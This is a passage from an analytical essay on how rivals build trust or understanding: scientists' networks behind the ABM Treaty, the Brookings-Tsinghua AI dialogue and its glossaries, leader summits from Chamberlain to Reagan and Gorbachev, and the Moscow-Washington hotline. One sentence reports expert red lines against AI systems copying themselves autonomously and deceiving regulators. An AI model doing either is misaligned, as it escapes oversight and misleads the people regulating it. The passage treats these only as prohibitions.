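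Trust plays a part in this process only when individuals judge how candid the others are. Meetings and shared concepts can produce mutual understanding without trust, and an official can adopt a good argument from an expert who trusts nobody on the other side.

### How the case against missile defences reached Moscow

Adler's study concerns the ABM Treaty, whose central idea came from the United States. In the late 1950s some American scientists and strategists who advised their government concluded that no defence could protect the population in a nuclear war. One was Jerome Wiesner, who had been staff director of a government study of the problem. In 1960 the journal Daedalus devoted an issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition published early the next year sold all 20,000 copies, unheard of for such a specialised work. Adler describes these experts as several factions that agreed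 on enough to unite against their rivals. They argued at home for about a decade before their ideas became the American negotiating position.

They argued that missile defences could make war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one also has a defence that can stop 90. If the other country fires all 1,000 first, 910 get through and the defence hardly matters. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads, only 100 remain for the reply, and the defence stops all but 10. The defence is therefore nearly useless to the victim of a surprise attack but very useful to the attacker, which gives the other country good reason to fear it and to build more missiles to overwhelm it.

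American scientists took this argument to their Soviet counterparts. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Americans and Soviets also met at the Dartmouth conferences, which had begun in 1959, and in a joint study group on disarmament, known as the Doty group, which started a ten-year series of meetings in 1965. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet scientists did not at first accept the idea that peace could rest on each side's ability to destroy the other, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them that both countries should limit their defences for that reason.

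The argument had not won over the Soviet leadership by June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, when President Lyndon Johnson met Premier Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued there against a race in missile defences, and Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and aggression immoral. Either the scientists' argument had not reached Kosygin, or he had rejected it. McNamara was also a poor messenger, because he ran the forces that Soviet defences were meant to stop. A Soviet physicist could make the same case in Moscow without asking anyone to take an American's word for it. This is probably the best reason to think that a network of experts can persuade leaders when a summit cannot.

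Five years later the Soviet government signed the treaty. Adler credits the American experts with the idea behind it, but he also lists other Soviet motives. Soviet leaders thought the Americans had a strong lead in technology and saw that missiles with several warheads were coming. They also wanted to secure their status as an equal power, improve relations with the West, and spend the savings on the civilian economy. The American lead is the hardest of these factors to separate from the scientists' influence, because a country that expects to lose a race in missile defences has good reason to limit them, whatever its experts believe about stability.

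Matthew Evangelista examined the Soviet side more closely, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he concludes that such contacts were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The book's publisher acknowledges that many observers think the activists' influence was negligible. Some of the evidence also needs careful handling. One document that Evangelista found particularly valuable is a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was trying to justify continued government support and so had a strong reason to exaggerate what Pugwash had achieved.

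If Adler and Evangelista are right, the experts persuaded the Soviet government to change its policy without needing to make it trust the United States. The experts' argument about missile defences concerns what the weapons do, and it is most convincing to someone who fears that the enemy will strike first.

### A network of two

The most productive network at SALT may have been just two people, Henry Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. From 1969 they met privately while the official delegations negotiated in Helsinki and Vienna. In May 1971 this back channel produced a compromise on the Soviet proposal to deal with defences first. The two governments would concentrate on defences but agree on some limits on offensive missiles at the same time. Most of the American delegation knew nothing about the compromise until it was nearly finished.

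Steinberg (1985), in *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations*, explains why such a channel can succeed where formal talks fail. When every department with a stake takes part in a decision, positions form slowly and are hard to change. Delegates who face each other directly also worry about their status and reputation as bargainers, so they are reluctant to make concessions. Steinberg found that formal negotiations on both the nuclear test ban and SALT I frequently stalled, and that informal channels, which excluded most of the bureaucracy, led to concessions and progress. This complicates the expectation that official meetings build a useful network, because it suggests that the negotiators made progress by excluding most of its members.

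Kissinger and Dobrynin could both speak to the people who decided, and they met often enough for each to learn whether the other kept his promises. That is closer to trust than anything known about Pugwash, although a negotiator may also rely on a counterpart because he can guess the man's instructions. But leaving out the specialists caused problems. The May 1971 compromise did not settle whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, and the two sides had to return to that question before the 1972 summit. Steinberg concedes that such procedures have drawbacks, particularly in open societies. A network of two people is also fragile. Dobrynin stayed in Washington until 1986, but Kissinger left office in January 1977, and few of his colleagues had taken part in the conversations.

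### Who belongs, and who gives the orders

People who attend such meetings year after year are not typical of their countries. Organisers invite those who are willing to talk and pleasant to talk to, and people who think the meetings are foolish stay away. This can mislead the other side. The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Adler cites, estimated that about 90% of the American scientists who normally spoke in public about missile defence opposed it. A Soviet scientist who relied on such people to understand American policy in 1966 would have been surprised the next year, when the United States decided to build a light missile defence at 17 sites.

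One reply is that a good argument remains good even if it comes from an unrepresentative group. The members of Adler's community also argued among themselves, so they were not merely agreeable. This reply seems right about the spread of ideas, but someone who wants to know what the other government will do needs to meet people who disagree with the network. Current talks may also have a professional bias. China-US Focus criticizes unofficial AI dialogues for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy and the military, and few from industry or technical research.

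Experts from authoritarian states may have no influence at home, or may only carry instructions. The Chinese government controlled its Pugwash delegation and used it to pursue state interests, contrary to the rule that scientists took part as individuals. Evangelista and colleagues point out that the Americans also had official ties and at times kept in close touch with the White House, partly to raise their standing with foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the US government's arms control agency from using Pugwash to seek separate contacts with Soviet scientists.

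A delegate acting on government instructions is unlikely to give candid opinions, but can explain the government's position well and reliably carry messages back to it. Outsiders have few ways to influence a centralised state, but an idea that reaches its leader may then meet less organised opposition than it would in Washington.

Changes of staff are a harder problem. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studies the scientists and strategists who supported three types of cooperative nuclear programme between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. They had a network and wanted cooperation, yet many of the programmes eventually faltered. People have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. To train newcomers, Italian members of Pugwash founded a disarmament school, ISODARCO, in 1966, and by 2019 it had run courses for more than fifty years, including many seminars in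 China. Such training helps with ordinary turnover, but it does little if new leaders don't want what the trained people offer.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The closest US-China counterpart is the unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. At a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several members described how it began. The Americans proposed the dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled that trust between the two countries was very low and that there was much talk of an arms race in both capitals. The founders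 wanted a channel for each side to explain its intentions and its understanding of the technology.

The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time of the 2025 event, had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed the team's war games. The Chinese members included Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, and Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described a pool of nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States, not all of whom could attend every round. A pool that size gives the dialogue some protection against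 turnover.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole largely credited their good working relations to this privacy and to dinners and side conversations, which he thought had prepared them for the move online. Each side also circulated memos before the early rounds, and he found the ones on failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong, most useful. If either side believed that the other did not understand these dangers and would rush ahead, it would be tempted to cut corners too. The memos made that belief harder to hold. They were also more credible than simple assurances in one respect, because people who do not understand how a system fails cannot easily write a convincing account of it. But they were evidence only of competence, and a competent rival may still have hostile aims.

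Schneider began with simple hypothetical cases, including one that involved AI and nuclear use, and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote each scenario around an accident that could have been either country's. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she thought the differences between their proposals revealed a lot about what each considered most dangerous. Lu remembered that nobody in these discussions wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop.

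The dialogue has also outlasted several quarrels between the governments, although Xiao said that new sanctions sometimes made it harder to talk. Its survival is only weak evidence of trust, since both teams could also gain information by staying.

### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they lacked common definitions of key terms. They had a precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions. But when the AI teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared what each government's agencies had already published, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. They did not write joint definitions or look for a lowest common denominator.

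The result was two parallel glossaries, first published in August 2024. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) states that none of its definitions is official. At the next Munich meeting, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

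The glossaries' differences are probably more useful than their similarities. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, while the American entry does not. A glossary entry is limited evidence, but McNamara and Kosygin talked past each other about the same distinction in 1967. An American who notices the difference can at least ask what his Chinese counterparts count as defensive. China Daily quoted Dong as saying that comparing definitions helped the teams to "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

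The American definition of meaningful human control is also stricter than the phrase suggests. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and be properly trained on the weapon. Its designers and testers must also have made sure that people can control it. Someone who approves whatever the software recommends would not meet this definition. Sun raises a similar concern in a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper that proposes ways to prioritize military AI risks. Sun writes that in many systems with a human nominally in charge, that person has little real opportunity to intervene. Biden and Xi did not define human control when they endorsed it in 2024, so officials can cite the same principle and mean very different arrangements.

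Better definitions would clear up that confusion but would not create trust. If a Chinese officer tells an American that a missile system is under human control, the glossaries can help the American understand the claim, but not judge whether it is true.

Xiao nevertheless believes that the dialogue built trust as well as mutual understanding among the experts, and Meserole described a high-trust setting. The participants did depend on each other's discretion. For years, any of them could have embarrassed the others by leaking what they had said, and they kept talking, expecting that nobody would. This is trust in the full sense, but the stakes were small and it extended to only a few dozen people. When a journalist asked at the 2025 event how the two militaries were using AI, Schneider replied that she did not think anyone in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. Sun writes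 in the response to Sisson that even the best technical schemes will not ensure stability without political trust, so he evidently does not think the experts' trust in one another can replace it.

### From the dialogue to the two presidents

In April 2024 Brookings reported that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November. Kahl said at the Brookings event that the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, credited the glossary with the agreement. That is hard to believe, because the first glossaries had been public for less than three months and contained no agreed definition of human control.

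Kahl's career makes it plausible that the Americans in the dialogue had access to decision-makers. But neither he nor anyone else at the event described a briefing that changed an official's mind. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop, so if the dialogue changed either government's position, it was more likely China's, where outsiders are least able to trace such influence.

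The two governments might also have agreed without a dialogue. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, leaving out international declarations to capture what each country's institutions say at home. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of AI risk they tracked except privacy. The documents covered AI policy in general, not nuclear weapons, but the result shows that shared concerns are not good evidence that a dialogue influenced either side.

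The dates support only the smaller claim that the experts had found common ground on human control months before the presidents announced it. Officials who knew this could raise the subject with less fear of a rebuff. Kahl has since proposed a more specific pledge, that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control. If the governments adopt it, that will be much stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence than their agreement on human control, which Washington had already accepted.

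### Other unofficial dialogues

Scientists from both countries also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their first statement, made at Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action. They later agreed in Beijing on specific red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Scientists can be this specific partly because their signatures do not bind any government.

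In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao writes that several unofficial dialogues have continued quietly despite the tension, on subjects including cyberattacks, biological risks and the loss of control over AI systems. In Xiao's experience, many experts on both sides have similar worries, and the meetings are valuable because they reduce misunderstanding. Sun calls such dialogues a supplementary channel that can keep communication going and build a consensus among experts that official talks can use later. Both take part in such dialogues and have an interest in praising them, which makes their modest claims notable.

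Unofficial talks can also do harm. Guest and Williams warn that discussing advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable a country's systems already are. Revealing those capabilities may help the other side avoid a miscalculation, but it may also show them where to attack. Participants therefore need to decide before they meet what they are willing to reveal, and the people best able to judge that are often technical experts who are not at the talks.

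## Trust between leaders

The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue risked little more than their reputations by trusting each other. A head of government can risk far more on an opinion of another leader, and most seem to think they have to meet that leader to form one. Several political scientists also think leaders need to meet, but they disagree about what a meeting adds that a letter or an envoy could not.

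### Reading a face, or forming a bond

Marcus Holmes (2013) argues in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* that leaders who meet in person can read each other's intentions with more certainty than bargaining models predict. Theorists have mostly dismissed summits as cheap talk, because leaders have reasons to deceive each other. Holmes replies that the human brain has processes devoted to working out other people's intentions from cues they give in person. He relies heavily on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when someone performs an action and when that person watches another perform it.

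This evidence may be too weak for the purpose. *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* gives these cells only a fairly minimal role in how people understand each other. Recognising that a man is reaching for a cup is also very different from knowing whether he will keep a promise. And people are poor at catching liars. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people told lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, a leader who thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is sincere, then meets him and judges him sincere, should raise his estimate only to 44%. Holmes's partial answer is that people read more specific intentions more accurately. A meeting might therefore reveal whether a president means to sign next week, but not what his country will want in ten years.

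Nicholas Wheeler describes a "bonded trust" in which leaders stop weighing the risk of betrayal. Knowing that the other leader is telling the truth would not be enough to produce it. He thinks it can arise once two leaders identify with each other's interests and recognise each other's humanity. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) take four conditions for such a bond from the sociologist Randall Collins: the leaders must be physically together, keep outsiders out, concentrate on the same thing and share a mood. Some of the supporting research is on religious ritual and speed dating, which are very different from a nuclear summit. The shared mood condition is also nearly circular, because a historian who knows that two leaders got on will easily conclude that they shared a mood. Holmes and Wheeler admit that earlier research, including their own, was biased towards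 meetings that went well. Bonding can also be dangerous, because a leader who no longer weighs the risk of betrayal may be slow to notice when it grows.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, claim only that leaders treat their impressions of each other as evidence of sincerity, not that they should. Their main cases are Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, and Ronald Reagan. Leaders' accounts of such impressions can mislead, because they may credit their own judgement of character for decisions they made for other reasons. Letters written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes a letter Chamberlain sent his sister in September 1938, while he was negotiating with Hitler over Czechoslovakia and six months before German troops marched into Prague. Chamberlain thought he saw "hardness & ruthlessness"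 in Hitler's face, but had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word.

Almost no account fits this letter well. Chamberlain did see something true in Hitler's face, as Holmes would expect, but then set it aside. Holmes's later book, *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, treats Chamberlain's private intuitions separately from his public declarations, but the letter was private. Chamberlain seems to have trusted his own effect on Hitler, since he also told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over him. By mid-1934, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had already concluded from German conduct, speeches and broadcasts, and from Hitler's own writings, that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in eastern Europe.

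### What Reagan learned before he met Gorbachev

Reagan too learned something important about his adversary without a summit. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. Some Soviet officers feared that it was cover for a real attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Over the following months American officials learned of this alarm, partly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were.

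Reagan was probably moving in this direction already. That autumn he had watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and attended a briefing on American war plans. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that his government ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. He later recalled being surprised that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States.

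Reagan was acquiring what Wheeler and Ken Booth call "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused the fear. Holmes and Wheeler regard face-to-face meetings as one way to acquire it. Reagan acquired at least some of it two years before he met Mikhail Gorbachev, and it gave him a reason to want talks, whereas advocates of dialogue usually expect the talks to come first and produce the sensibility.

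### Geneva and Reykjavik

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, believes this made a summit possible. He and Reagan met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November. Their first private conversation was scheduled for 15 minutes but ran well over. When an aide wondered whether to interrupt, Secretary of State George Shultz told him that anyone who thought they should interrupt should not have his job. *Geneva Summit (1985)* explains the length by the interpreting rather than by personal chemistry. In private sessions the interpreters waited for each remark to end before translating it, which roughly doubles the length of a conversation. The two leaders spent about five hours in these sessions, so they probably talked for only about two and a half.

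In *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, delivered on his return, Reagan (1985) described mutual understanding rather than trust. He said there had been no meeting of minds on fundamentals, "but we understand each other better". In December he was still saying, in public and in private, that Gorbachev remained dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. Soviet behaviour had also changed little. Gorbachev had suspended nuclear tests that summer, but Yarhi-Milo finds that none of his proposals in 1985 or 1986 was costly enough to reveal much about his aims.

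One of those proposals, made in January 1986, was to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated it as pure propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The Geneva meeting may have made him more receptive, but he had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for years, so he might have welcomed the same proposal from a leader he had never met.

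At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. They failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted the Americans to confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan promised to share the finished shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

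This exchange is a better test of trust than anything the two leaders said about liking each other. To accept, Gorbachev would have had to give up his missiles trusting Reagan's word, which would not have bound Reagan's successors. Reagan would have had to give up a defence he regarded as insurance against cheating. After knowing each other for 11 months, neither would expose his country to that risk. According to History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* (2006), a deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed.

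At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev each learned how far the other would go on offensive weapons, and Gorbachev learned that Reagan would not trade SDI away. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) published records of the meeting from both countries in *The Reykjavik File*. In a later collection that runs to 1991, they describe the summits as a process of learning on both sides and argue that Geneva and Reykjavik reduced Moscow's sense of threat. If they are right, Reykjavik, which Time magazine's cover summed up as "NO DEAL" (New Statesman, 2016), did more for later agreements than the friendlier meeting at Geneva.

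### The INF Treaty and Reagan's change of mind

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles must wait for one on SDI. He may have acted on what he had learned at Reykjavik, but Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, were also arguing that SDI was no reason to delay cuts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed in Washington that December, abolished a class of land-based missiles and let each country inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

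Gorbachev made a substantial concession by accepting the American terms on missiles, and Yarhi-Milo names this as a major reason why Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider Soviet intentions in 1987. The public remarks she cites on Gorbachev's trustworthiness begin that June, after both the concession and two summits. Even then Reagan was unsure what was happening in Moscow. She finds that two events in the spring of 1988 persuaded him and Shultz: Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed reforms that included competitive elections, secret ballots and an independent judiciary. In Moscow that May, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

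The personal relationship contributed to trust through private requests and promises. Reagan had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. Each permit was a small concession for Moscow, but Reagan had asked for it himself and counted it among the "real deeds". In September 1987, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him, and Gorbachev confirmed it publicly five months later. Keeping a private promise makes the next one more credible, and a leader who never meets his counterpart has fewer chances to receive such promises.

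### Two explanations that need no friendship

Kydd attributes Reagan's change of mind to Gorbachev's actions. A Soviet government that still wanted to dominate Europe would have been much less willing to destroy twice as many missiles as the United States, leave Afghanistan, or announce in December 1988 that it would cut its forces by half a million troops. Early gestures such as the pause in nuclear testing changed few minds because a hostile government could also have made them without giving up much. This account fits the timing of Reagan's change of mind better than personal chemistry does. If chemistry were the cause, we would expect a larger change after the Geneva summit.

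This does not explain why Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same deeds as Shultz and never changed his view. In 1990 he wrote that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive plans. Weinberger began with a darker view than Shultz, but this cannot fully account for the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benign Soviet government had a 60% chance of leaving Afghanistan and a hostile one had a 20% chance. If Shultz starts with a 0.30 chance that Soviet intentions are benign, the withdrawal should raise his estimate to 0.56. If Weinberger starts at 0.05, his estimate should still rise to about 0.14. To keep his estimate unchanged, he had to believe that a hostile government was as likely to leave as a benign one.

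Yarhi-Milo mentions several possible reasons. Weinberger may have ignored whatever did not fit his beliefs, and he treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as decisive evidence, and still did in 2002. He also had much less contact with Soviet leaders. The White House's *Joint Statement* (1985) lists seven senior Americans who attended the Geneva summit with Reagan, and Weinberger is not among them. His limited contact gives the personal account some support, although he might have been included in the summit if his views had been more open.

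Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth start further back, with the Soviet economy. Growth had slowed, the armed forces and the empire consumed a large share of output, and isolation from multinational production left Soviet technology further behind each year. They argue that even conservatives in Moscow could offer no affordable alternative to retreat, so another leader would have come under pressure to do much the same. (This differs from the popular claim that Reagan's military build-up forced Gorbachev's hand. William Taubman's biography of Gorbachev plays down the build-up, as War on the Rocks notes.)

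Economic decline probably best explains why Moscow needed relief. But it does not explain why Americans felt reassured, because the US defence establishment believed throughout these years that Soviet military power was growing. It is also hard to reconcile with Kydd's account. If poverty would have forced any Soviet government to make these concessions, a hostile government would have made them too, so they revealed little about Gorbachev's aims. American intelligence analysts reasoned in roughly this way in their estimates from 1985 to 1987, explaining his initiatives as an attempt to gain relief from competition while preserving Soviet power.

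A hostile government short of money has good reason to cut missiles and leave an expensive war, but much less reason to hold competitive elections, which save no money and may weaken its hold on power. Gorbachev's domestic reforms were therefore the most informative evidence of his intentions, and they helped finally convince Reagan. Soviet decline created the need for change, but Gorbachev chose to go much further than a temporary respite required, and Reagan was persuaded mostly by what he did. The meetings probably helped Reagan interpret those actions sooner than he otherwise would have. George Breslauer and Richard Ned Lebow, whom Holmes and Wheeler quote, think that with a different general secretary Reagan might have remained an anti-Soviet ideologue. That seems right, but it is as much about what Gorbachev did as about how the two men got on.

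### What leaders see and what intelligence services count

Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. They might rely on costly actions, such as interventions and treaties, on military strength, or on whatever is vivid to them personally or falls within their organisation's expertise. She tested these possibilities on the Carter administration, Reagan's second term, and Britain in the 1930s, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports as well as interviews.

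In all three cases, leaders and their intelligence services relied on different evidence. Leaders relied on certain actions and on impressions from meetings, and seldom on the size of the other side's arsenal. Reagan liked to say that nations are armed because they mistrust each other, and not the reverse. The intelligence services reasoned mainly from weapons, because they knew how to track them. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in the late 1970s, but those that rated Soviet forces more highly also considered Moscow more aggressive.

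The American estimates were partly circular because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces to infer intentions. They overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s and did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, a year after Reagan and Shultz had revised theirs. Even five days after the Berlin Wall fell, one of their estimates included a warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

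Yarhi-Milo calls leaders' reliance on personal impressions extremely risky. She did not ask who was right, so her findings do not show that leaders should trust their own impressions. Chamberlain felt as sure of Hitler as Reagan later did of Gorbachev. Specialists did not necessarily restrain such confidence. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that when Carter read the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev differently, he had to allow that the president might understand Brezhnev better, because Turner had never met him. All of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern democracies judging dictatorships, so they are a poor guide to how leaders in Beijing judge Americans.

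Leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions from different evidence, which suggests that talks on military AI would be useful to them in different ways. An agency that infers intentions from weapons will find little to count in either a summit or software. A conversation may still convince a president, even though his own analysts give it no weight.

### Paris and Vienna

Summits can also do damage. In September 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev visited President Dwight Eisenhower at Camp David, and afterwards assured people at home that Eisenhower wanted peace. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The US government claimed that the plane had been studying the weather, but Khrushchev then announced that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. He suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight, which gave the president a chance to avoid blame,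 but Eisenhower took responsibility. When the leaders gathered in Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped but would not apologise, and the summit collapsed before it reached its agenda.

Khrushchev learned very little about American spying from Eisenhower's admission, because Soviet radar had tracked the U-2 flights since 1956. Joslyn Barnhart's work on humiliation helps explain why he still reacted so strongly. She argues that people who identify with a state feel humiliated when others treat it with less respect than they think it deserves, and that its leaders may then act aggressively to restore its standing. Eisenhower's admission turned a secret that Khrushchev could tolerate into a public insult. Their earlier friendship made the insult worse, because Khrushchev had risked his reputation for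 good judgement by trusting Eisenhower. Another explanation is that Khrushchev expected little from the summit anyway, since he had critics in Moscow and Beijing and the Western powers had shown no sign of giving way over Berlin. But if Barnhart is even partly right, a leader who publicly declares his trust in another leader gives the other side a new way to humiliate him.

Khrushchev met the next president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy said afterwards that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me", but also that both men knew better at the end where they stood. Holmes and Wheeler treat the meeting as a negative bond, in which one leader dominates the other, and as proof that leaders can understand each other's intentions without coming to trust each other. They see strong evidence that Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy contributed significantly to his decision to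 put nuclear missiles in Cuba the following year.

That may overstate the effect of two days of conversation. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to offset the American lead in long-range missiles, and the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs had damaged Kennedy's reputation before Vienna. Still, the case shows that a meeting can reveal, or seem to reveal, a weakness that a leader could have hidden in a letter. It should also worry people who value talks only for their information, because Khrushchev left Vienna with a mistaken belief about Kennedy's resolve.

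### When a leader leaves office

When George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, he had been vice-president for eight years and had met Gorbachev, so he was well placed to inherit the relationship. He nevertheless ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union and did not hold a summit with Gorbachev until that December, at Malta. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev's peace offensive was meant to divide the Western allies. Bush did come to trust Gorbachev, but he had to reach that view largely for himself, helped by further Soviet actions, above all Moscow's acceptance of the fall of communist governments in eastern Europe. Any rapport Trump has with Xi will be similarly tested when Trump leaves office.

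Personal trust between leaders might nevertheless have effects that last after they leave office. One view of arms control is that governments that trust each other need less verification, meaning checks on whether a party keeps an agreement. In *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, Alecsandru (2020) favours the view that governments need some trust before they can agree on checks, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also see things that a rival could exploit. If so, leaders who trust each other can use the short time they have to accept inspections that will continue under successors who do not. She tests the idea on SALT II and two later treaties, one negotiated by George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin and the other by Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev. Each pair of leaders had to build trust anew.

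The INF Treaty followed this pattern for a while. Its inspections continued until 2001, long after Reagan and Gorbachev had left office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. But a successor can also abandon a treaty. The first Trump administration withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Van der Horst and Niu note in *Navigating Multipolarity* that it also cited the missile advantage of China, which had never been a party to the treaty.

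## Verification, notification and incident rules

Rivals have found several ways to cooperate without relying on each other's word. Some let each side check what the other does. The INF Treaty, for example, gave American inspectors the right to enter Soviet missile sites, regardless of what the US government thought of the Soviet leader. Other methods only make a dangerous surprise less likely.

### The hotline

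During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. The link used teleprinters, not telephones, and each side wrote in its own language. Operators tested the line every hour. The State Department account in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a radio circuit that took over if the cable failed. Kennedy (1963) called the link a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

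The first substantive message came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Kosygin's message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. and that he and Johnson exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. The most useful exchange came on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help. Johnson told Kosygin where the planes were going and why, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what their crews saw.

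Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast and replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. A ceasefire took hold that day.

Simon and Simon note in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* that Moscow began most of the exchanges, gave the hotline no special diplomatic significance, and used it far more broadly than was intended under the 1963 agreement. They conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and that it loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up, because a leader's message achieves little until his ambassadors have matching instructions.

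Using a hotline may still require some trust. Miller (2024), in *Hotlines*, cites the conclusion that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want the crisis resolved. This takes less trust than believing the person is honest, since even a liar may want to avoid a nuclear war. Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, argue that leaders without a personal bond can trust each other temporarily if they keep the line private and both regard the situation as a crisis. The Soviets seemed to care who was at the other end. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson recalled that in 1967 they asked more than once when President Johnson would be at the machine.

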